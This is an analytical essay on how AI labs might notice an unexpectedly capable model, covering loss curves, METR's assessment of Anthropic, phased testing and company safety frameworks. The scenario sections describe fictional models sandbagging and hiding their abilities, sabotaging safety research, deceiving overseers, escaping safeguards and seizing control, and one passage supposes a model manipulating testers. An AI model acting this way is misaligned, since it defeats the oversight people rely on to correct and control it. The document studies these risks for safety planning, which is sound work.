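The most worrying explanation is that AI was already speeding up the research, which would be an early sign of the feedback in the previous section's simple model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. But this prediction doesn't show that AI caused the change in early 2026.

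A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss record bends at almost exactly that time. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for another large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but considers it the default that others have to beat.

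The backlog explanation makes the acceleration look much smaller. If OpenAI had spread the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra evenly over the two and a half years between them, its loss would have fallen by about 0.057 a year. That is still more than twice the old rate, but the old rate includes the years when pretraining stalled. The fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements if the backlog explanation is right, but stay fast or get faster if AI-assisted research is the main cause. It will take several more models to tell which explanation is right.

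The bend could also be partly an artifact of measurement. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. thezvi doubts that the shape of the graph is an artifact, but mentions another possible problem. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newer tokens contain more text on average, so they are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the graph understates the progress made in 2024, which makes the early line too flat and exaggerates the later acceleration. The change in tokens could not have caused the drop in 2026.

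Ord also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested a version of this objection by measuring 19 downloadable models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data. The three losses were closely correlated. This makes the objection less likely to matter, though OpenAI's models could differ from the downloadable ones.

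Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published on December 4 in reply to Pachocki, provides a rough check. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to 机器之心's report, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 in November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the acceleration, because the last model is an unreleased internal one, while the others are dated by their release.

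Both companies' losses have therefore fallen faster in 2026, so OpenAI's test sample is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But Anthropic's curve bends less sharply. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had been catching up.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

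Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its record but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. The argument uses a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. 机器之心's report gives the AECI scores of four OpenAI models next to their losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
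|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than both but scores 12 points below o3, so an alarm based only on loss would have gone off for the weaker model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all have a loss of about 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

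Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the lab has measured the loss. A lab can apply different amounts of reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model and get two products with very different abilities but the same recorded loss. A jump at this stage may therefore not show up in the loss at all. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A surprisingly low loss is therefore a reason to expect a strong model, but a model with an ordinary loss may also be strong.

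Ivanov estimated that about half of the progress in downloadable models did not show up in their loss, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A formula based on each model's loss and release date predicted the 19 downloadable models' scores on Epoch AI's index well. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. It's unclear whether this applies to the leading labs, which may do much more reinforcement learning.

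The reverse also happened in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching acceleration. In a research note of December 5, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested that loss and test scores can diverge because loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token. Models also differ in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem, and improving that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes.

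On this account, OpenAI's models got better at long reasoning while their loss was nearly flat, and later gained more from pretraining, so the combined score could have risen steadily. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a preliminary note, and it needs more data. If it is right, a lab could be badly surprised when both skills improve quickly at once, even if neither is improving faster than it has before.

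### Research speed at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research, the best evidence should come from inside a lab. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal training data and the test scores of its unreleased models, and talked to Anthropic's researchers. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

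*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether the model has succeeded. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

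METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026 to AI, and described this as a subjective estimate. It ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. METR had the right to say where redactions affected its conclusions, so readers at least know which claims they have to take on trust.

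One outside reader, nostalgebraist, explains the public data differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same one-time increase from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later.

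Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* somewhat supports the link with reinforcement learning. It found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of the four measures it studied. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. METR itself thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so its account and nostalgebraist's disagree mainly about 2026.

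Another reading, from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), is that Anthropic had an actual jump. After redrawing METR's graph, dprkay suspects a substantial jump with Mythos, a larger family of Anthropic models, followed by a moderate acceleration. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump fits well if the later trend is also 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. After a one-time jump, a lab could update its plans once, but after a lasting acceleration the new plans would soon be out of date too. The lab could not tell which had happened from the scores of the first surprisingly strong model.

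### How a lab would notice

The earliest sign would probably come from comparing the model's loss during training with the curve the lab predicted from smaller runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4's final loss was accurately predicted from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The check takes little compute and only requires the model to predict text. If the loss were far below the forecast, staff would first have to make sure that the test text had not leaked into the training data, which they could do by measuring the loss again on text written after they collected that data.

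Because loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a lab also has to test the model's ability at intervals during that stage. Staff can run the same tests on each saved copy of the model and compare the results with a forecast. dprkay puts Anthropic's recent trend at about 29 AECI points a year. At that rate, a model eleven months ahead of schedule would score about 27 points above the forecast.

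A 27-point difference should be easy to see. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-5.2 at 152 on Epoch's own index, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 157, so 27 points is more than three times the width of that range. A five-point difference would be hard to tell from noise. The unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, a gap of about three months of progress at dprkay's rate.

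This only works if the tests are hard enough. If the last model got 95 out of 100 questions right, the next one can gain at most five points, however much better it is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR has responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such a task could be a good alarm because current models do so badly at it that a sudden improvement would stand out. But people have to judge the results, so the task takes too long to run every day.

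Staff would also notice that the model was unusually helpful in their own work, but their impressions are a poor measure. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company overall was progressing only twice as fast as before. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which experienced programmers believed the AI tools of early 2025 had made them faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer with them.

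Testing a much stronger model can itself be dangerous. A normal set of tests may involve thousands of requests, some of which let the model run code or produce text for people to read. A misaligned model with very strong hacking skills might find a flaw in the test software or manipulate one of the testers before anyone has looked at its scores. One proposal, phased testing, starts with tests that give the model almost no way to affect anything and widens them step by step.

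The first test might consist of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. The software would set the probability of every output except A, B, C and D to zero, so the model could only pick a letter. Each answer would carry at most two bits of information, so the model could output at most 200 bits, or 25 bytes, over the whole test. If the lab expected a score of about 40 and the model got 80, chance could not explain the result, and the lab could pause before running anything riskier. If the score was as expected, staff would move on to short written answers, then code in a sandbox, then long tasks with tools.

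This should take little work at first, since labs already have most of the tests and would mainly need to reorder them and add alarms. The later precautions could be burdensome, for instance if the lab had to keep a model on isolated computers and limit its contact with people. A vastly superhuman model might also escape even a very restricted test.

A more practical weakness is that the model can only answer with a letter, so it has no room to work through a problem. The test would therefore miss roughly the same improvements that loss misses, including any gain in how well the model uses long reasoning. A model could pass the first stage with an ordinary score and turn out to be far stronger when the lab let it write at length. A jump might first appear whenever the lab widened the tests, so the lab would have to check the results each time before going further. A model may also perform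 below its ability when tested, so even a complete set of unsurprising scores would leave some doubt.

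## Written scenarios of a lab surprised by its own model

Several writers on AI risk have used detailed stories to try to work out what a lab would do after training a model far more capable than it expected. Theoretical arguments and measurements are of little help with that question, although they bear on how far a model might exceed its forecast. In some of the stories the lab never realises what it has trained, and in others it finds out and has to decide how to respond.

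### Labs that find out too late

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous writer gwern, has the most mundane beginning of these scenarios. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook has written a paper on software that designs AI systems automatically. A reviewer asks for error bars because the results varied a lot and a few runs scored anomalously high. The high scores were a warning, but the researcher sees no reason to worry about them and starts another run, expecting only a slightly better paper. The run produces an AI that takes over the world.

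Yudkowsky and Soares give the fictional lab in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) much better defences. The book includes a long story about a company, Galvanic, and its new reasoning model, Sable. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes to a video version of the story, collects many of the key passages. Galvanic has used a new training method, so nobody knows in advance what Sable will be able to do. The company runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on a batch of mathematics problems. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English, and it produces over a trillion of these lists. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think that many words.

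Galvanic has tested all of its half-dozen or so safeguards against escape on earlier models, but Sable's thinking drifts so far from those models' that the relevant alarm never goes off. Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. Galvanic sees nothing unusual and continues its normal work, including training Sable further on its own answers. Sable escapes, and a pandemic follows.

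### Labs that have to choose

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain through a series of models. OpenBrain wants to automate AI research, so it expects each model to be strong. In January 2027, its safety team finds that the latest one, Agent-2, might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company decides not to release it. Agent-2's full abilities are known only to the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies inside the company. China steals the weights in February.

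By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, which together make about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. OpenBrain wanted a model this capable, but there is indirect evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been sabotaging it. Tools that read the model's internal activity also pick up a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover.

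The safety team asks the company to freeze Agent-4 and go back to the previous model. The company's leaders are interested, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally.

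*AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Officials come to depend on Agent-5, the public gets access in 2028, and the AI eventually kills everyone.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's oversight committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. The company cuts off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions copies in isolation. The copies tell contradictory lies, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement is much easier to monitor but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain regains its lead largely because the US government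 makes other American labs sell OpenBrain most of their computing power.

The committee sees the same evidence in both endings, and only two of its ten votes have to change to get from one to the other. The slowdown vote depends partly on public pressure, which exists only because someone leaked the memo.

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), a fictional news report posted on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic voluntarily stopping the training of new models while it continues to sell its existing ones. The company's board approves the decision, as does a trust whose members own no shares. Anthropic explains that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. Anonymous sources add that the newest Claude model obeyed its guidelines only superficially, and that weaker models could no longer monitor it.

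Within two days, AI-linked companies lose more than $800 billion in market value. Five governments call for emergency negotiations, and China expresses concern. OpenAI carries on and offers jobs to Anthropic's staff.

### A company that gets what it wanted

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra, describes a contrasting case in which a company called Magma deliberately trains a very powerful model, Alex. Cotra assumes that Magma builds the strongest model it can, that ordinary training methods are enough to produce one that can do advanced science, and that the company takes only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra makes these assumptions to show what would follow from them, without claiming that all of them are true.

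During training, Alex has no direct access to the internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an earlier version. It behaves well because it is rewarded both for good behaviour and for appearing to behave well. Magma then deploys many copies to do research in the outside world, so Alex doesn't need to escape. The copies work so fast that their supervisors lose track of what they are doing, and they eventually seize control.

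Magma correctly forecasts its model's abilities and has a plan that suits them, but it fails because it is wrong about the model's aims. A lab could therefore avoid every unexpected capability jump and still end up in the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

| Story | What the lab expected | What it got | Who noticed, and when | First decision, and who made it | Did the system stay inside? |
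|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gwern | Error bars for a paper | An AI that takes over the world | A reviewer queried odd scores beforehand, but nobody stopped the AI in time | One researcher starts another run | No |
| Sable | A better reasoning model that existing alarms could watch | A model that hides its abilities and escapes | Nobody in time | Galvanic continues its normal training | No |
| *AI 2027*, race | An automated AI researcher | One that works against the company | The safety team, before the next model exists | Leaders keep using it, then a committee votes 6–4 to continue | At first, but the company later releases its successor |
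| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same | The same | The same | Leaders keep using it, then a committee votes 6–4 to slow down | Yes, until the company shuts it down |
| *Anthropic’s Pause* | A stronger Claude model | A model that its safety methods can't handle | Staff, in internal tests | Anthropic's leaders, board and trust stop new training runs | Apparently yes |
| Cotra | A very powerful AI scientist | The same, with hidden aims | Staff see good behaviour until after deployment | Magma deploys many copies | No, the company lets it out |

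### Staff, rivals and research

None of these labs discovers its problem through a surprisingly high test score, although that is probably how a real lab would first notice a jump in capability. MoogleBook's researcher assumes high scores are noise, and Sable deliberately keeps its scores down. OpenBrain updates its models every day, so they improve steadily and there is no final result to surprise the lab. In *AI 2027* and the Anthropic story, staff become alarmed because of evidence about the model's aims. Such evidence is much harder to interpret than a score, and OpenBrain's executives can reasonably reply that the tools reading Agent-4's thoughts sometimes give false alarms.

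The writers largely agree that a lab would respond to a warning by training the bad behaviour away. OpenBrain sometimes does this without knowing whether it has fixed the cause. Cotra expects that if Magma caught Alex trying to seize control, it would penalise the attempt in training, and that Alex might learn to be more patient. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about real labs in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website. They contrast AI developers with NASA's engineers, who could trace the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 to its probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line. AI developers, they say, can't examine a model's failures in such detail, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This claim is about current practice, so it is easier to check than anything in the stories.

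Rivals matter much more in some stories than in others. The two-month gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent is the main argument against a pause, and OpenBrain accepts it in one ending. MoogleBook's researcher is under pressure only from a reviewer. Yudkowsky and Soares include just one AI as smart as Sable, and If Anyone Builds It, the book's website, defends this as partly a matter of realism. So a lab can miss a jump in capability even without close competitors, but once it knows what it has, the risk of pausing depends largely on how far behind the next lab is.

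The disruption from freezing a model also depends on how much work the lab has already handed to it. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 for most of its research and for its computer security, so if it froze the model, it would lose its best research system and its security at once. Stopping would have been much less disruptive in January, when every OpenBrain researcher was managing a team of AIs but people still understood the work.

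### What the stories are worth as evidence

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* happens only if AI greatly speeds up research, China stays close, the model turns against the company, the safety team notices, someone leaks the memo, the government steps in, and the committee is split. If each of these seven events had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven would be about 8%. Even at 90% each, it would be about 48%.

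A detailed scenario can feel more believable than a general claim because each event seems to explain the next. But the general claim is often more useful, because it can still be true when details of the scenario turn out to be wrong. For example, a lab might keep using a dangerous model because a rival is close, even if there is no theft, leak or committee.

Authors also decide how competent the lab is. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that they gave the company strong precautions to challenge Sable. If Galvanic had none, readers might think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. But in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* they admit that a careless lab is partly easier to write about. They could have invented a more paranoid company and had a much smarter AI escape from it later. Sable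 wins in either version, so the story illustrates how precautions might fail but isn't evidence that they would.

Writers also have to steer a scenario toward a good outcome. *AI 2027* says its race ending was not written to reach any particular result. The slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to get from a bad situation to a good outcome. That difficulty is weak evidence that such situations are hard to escape, though it may also reflect what the writers already believed.

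Agreement between the stories is weaker evidence than it would be if the writers had worked independently. Larsen did research at MIRI, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, and the Anthropic story mentions Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Writers also have little reason to publish a story in which staff trace an astonishing score to a bug in the test, although this probably happens often at real labs.

80,000 Hours' list of resources on the book, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, includes a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The charge in that title fits the Sable story fairly well, because a model that passes every test may be safe or may be hiding its abilities as Sable does. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, so a lack of warnings would not count against their view. But researchers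 could test some of the story's claims, such as the claim that safeguards that work on one model fail on a much stronger one.

gwern's story drew a different objection. It uses only known kinds of neural network and links many of its steps to published research. One commenter complained that many of the links don't support the claims attached to them, though others disputed this. Another had read many of the cited papers and still could not work out how the AI was built. That reader also wondered why slightly weaker systems had not already taken over, which is close to Christiano's argument against sudden jumps. Even if each link were sound, the papers would show only that the parts can exist separately. The surprise in the story comes from their combination.

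### How *AI 2027* has held up

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong but, by his group's account, correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping US controls on chip exports.

The AI Futures Project has since checked its newer story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The largest miss it highlighted was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. In the story, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. At 65% of the predicted pace, AI would go from automating programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth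 in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have moved both later and earlier. The group has stressed that 2027 was its single most likely year and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, reported that his median was then 2029. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on its own versions of the group's models, Kokotajlo and Lifland returned to earlier dates in early 2026. FutureSearch had at first found the scenario farfetched because it expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. A year later, it considered many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

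The February grade may also be out of date. In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR estimated in October that speed at Anthropic had doubled, with roughly 80% of the increase due to AI, which would make AI's contribution a factor of about 1.8. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and METR's is uncertain, but they give little reason to think the story is still running far behind.

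All of this evidence concerns trends, and a scenario could get every trend right and still be wrong about how people would act. The vote, the leak and the safety team's memo all take place in 2027, so nobody can check them yet. The authors consider their forecasts much less reliable after 2026. They think the progress they assign to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. If it took five years, the committee would have more time to investigate Agent-4 and a much easier decision to make.

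One of the graded predictions, the size of OpenBrain's lead, does affect that decision. The story puts other companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but the group judged in early 2026 that the top American labs were zero to two months apart. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the group's blog, puts two American rivals one month behind. With a one-month lead, a company that stopped for six weeks to investigate its model would lose its lead before it finished.

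The authors recommend neither ending. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the slowdown was a "terrifying path", not one to aim for. In July 2026 the group published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would slow research, force labs to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe its central step as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions. In effect, the proposal is meant to prevent the choice that OpenBrain's committee faces.

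### Plans that the stories show to be missing

Scenarios are better at exposing gaps in a plan than at predicting events, because a writer has to decide what each person does next. In *AI 2027*, for example, the lab OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only release outside the company as deployment. Since OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house, the institute learns nothing about them. A real agreement could have the same gap, which could be closed by adding one sentence.

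OpenBrain also has no rule about how much evidence would justify freezing a model. Its leaders put the burden of proof on the people who are worried, and those people never get proof while Agent-4 is running normally. A lab could decide beforehand which findings will trigger a temporary freeze, and make sure its security works without the newest model, so that a freeze is practical. Galvanic's mistake suggests also rechecking every alarm on each new model before relying on it.

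*Anthropic's Pause* leaves open what a lab should tell the world. One commenter called the story wish-fulfilment and argued that the real Anthropic believes in showing its evidence. In the commenter's view, if the company paused, it would have found something specific enough to frighten other specialists, and it would publish as much of that as it safely could. The author replied that the story was meant to imagine how the world would react to a pause, not to predict what a pause would look like.

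Another commenter sketched a messier scenario, in which the company has a two-month lead and begins with the cheapest fixes, while losing perhaps $2 billion of its value every day. After three weeks, 40% of the staff are working on the problem. After a month, half the lead is gone, and everyone wants to release a version of the model whose safety tests were inconclusive. The company also learns through back channels that other labs have seen similar behaviour in their own models.

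That last detail led a third reader to propose a system more reliable than back channels. The head of each lab could use it to signal privately that they were concerned about a model and willing to discuss a joint pause. If two of them did so, the system would put them in touch.

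## What company policies and laws say a lab must do

Unlike OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, real labs have written down in advance some of their rules for holding a model back. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a draft that December. Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's 2026 version.

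The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but legislators have since drawn on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Suppose a lab expects its next model to cross no new capability thresholds. Halfway through training, staff test a saved copy and find that it has crossed two. Only the testing team has used the model so far.

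Companies' policies differ on how to treat an unexpectedly capable model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The framework sets two levels in each area. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI expected a model below High and got one two levels up, the model would be Critical, the framework's highest level.

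Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which aren't successive levels of a single scale. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. Another concerns AI that people rely on so heavily that it could carry out disastrous sabotage. The last concerns AI that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that crosses two more thresholds than forecast could therefore be able to both design new weapons and replace the company's researchers.

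### What would have to stop

OpenAI has made the firmest promise. It requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. If it has not worked out adequate safeguards for a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has. Training would therefore stop in the test case, although OpenAI would write the standard for restarting it.

This promise is clear only if OpenAI is sure that the model is Critical. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A lab that got a surprising result mid-training would probably be just as unsure for days or weeks, and a strict reading of the promise to halt would let it keep training while it decided whether the model was Critical.

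Anthropic's policy does not include an automatic halt. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest in December. The policy includes strict recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

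Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it has matched their precautions.

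An unexpected jump is a likely way for a lab to get far ahead, so the promise about leading could matter a great deal. But applying it requires knowing what rivals have not released, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The two promises also leave a large gap. If one careless rival were three months behind, Anthropic would be neither clearly in the lead nor surrounded by careful competitors, so it would have no duty to delay, even though the pressure to continue would be greatest then. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

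Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without added safeguards. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind promised to review the safety argument for such a model before releasing it and, if the model has advanced AI-research abilities, before using it widely inside the company. Neither review has to happen before training continues.

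The April 2026 version of Google's framework raises the security standard for models that people could misuse. According to the critique of that version, the company must now defend against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including criminals. This would help in the test case because a thief could take the saved copy immediately, though a foreign intelligence service would be harder to stop.

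### Who would find out, and who would sign off

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its model adds little to the risks other companies already create. Anthropic also shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out something important.

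The public might not learn about such a system for months. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, and a model that only testers have used may not count as being in internal use.

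For example, suppose staff get the surprising result on March 1, researchers start using the model on April 1, and managers conclude on May 1 that its risks are much greater. The analysis would be due on May 31, thirteen weeks after the first test. If research moved at the pace of OpenBrain's Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of ordinary progress every week, 13 years' worth of progress would happen before the public learned about the model.

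An outside review would come later still, after Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had approved the report. The company requires a review when the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. It must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and it asks for public comments within 30 days.

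OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, examines the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI also has a legal obligation, because California's attorney general approved its corporate restructuring in 2025 only after the company signed a binding agreement. The agreement requires a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the newsletter Shopifreaks that drew on reporting by *Politico*. The committee can halt a release, which is a weaker power than stopping a training run.

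Google DeepMind's 2026 framework leaves out more. According to one critique, its new governance section is thin, and the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops if the model is Critical and no adequate safeguards exist | Continues, unless a promise about rivals applies | Continues |
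| Wide internal use | Needs safeguards that meet the Critical standard | Allowed, but may require a public analysis within 30 days | Needs a safety review for advanced AI-research abilities |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own governance bodies |
| Who can overrule them | Board | Board and trust must approve some arguments | Little outside check |

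### Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

All of these duties depend on what the company itself finds, and a dispute in early 2026 showed how much discretion that gives it. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

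An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework was less of a commitment because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. But it welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its notes on the policy that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It has since revised the threshold's definition twice.

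A model now crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company can also cross the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, AI plausibly caused much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, so doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for a factor of 81.

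This definition fits an intelligence explosion better than a single unexpected jump. If human researchers found a trick that made one model far stronger, progress would double that year, but AI would not have caused it. The model would cross the threshold only if it could replace the company's researchers, which would be hard to test in the middle of training. Anthropic also decided in July that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

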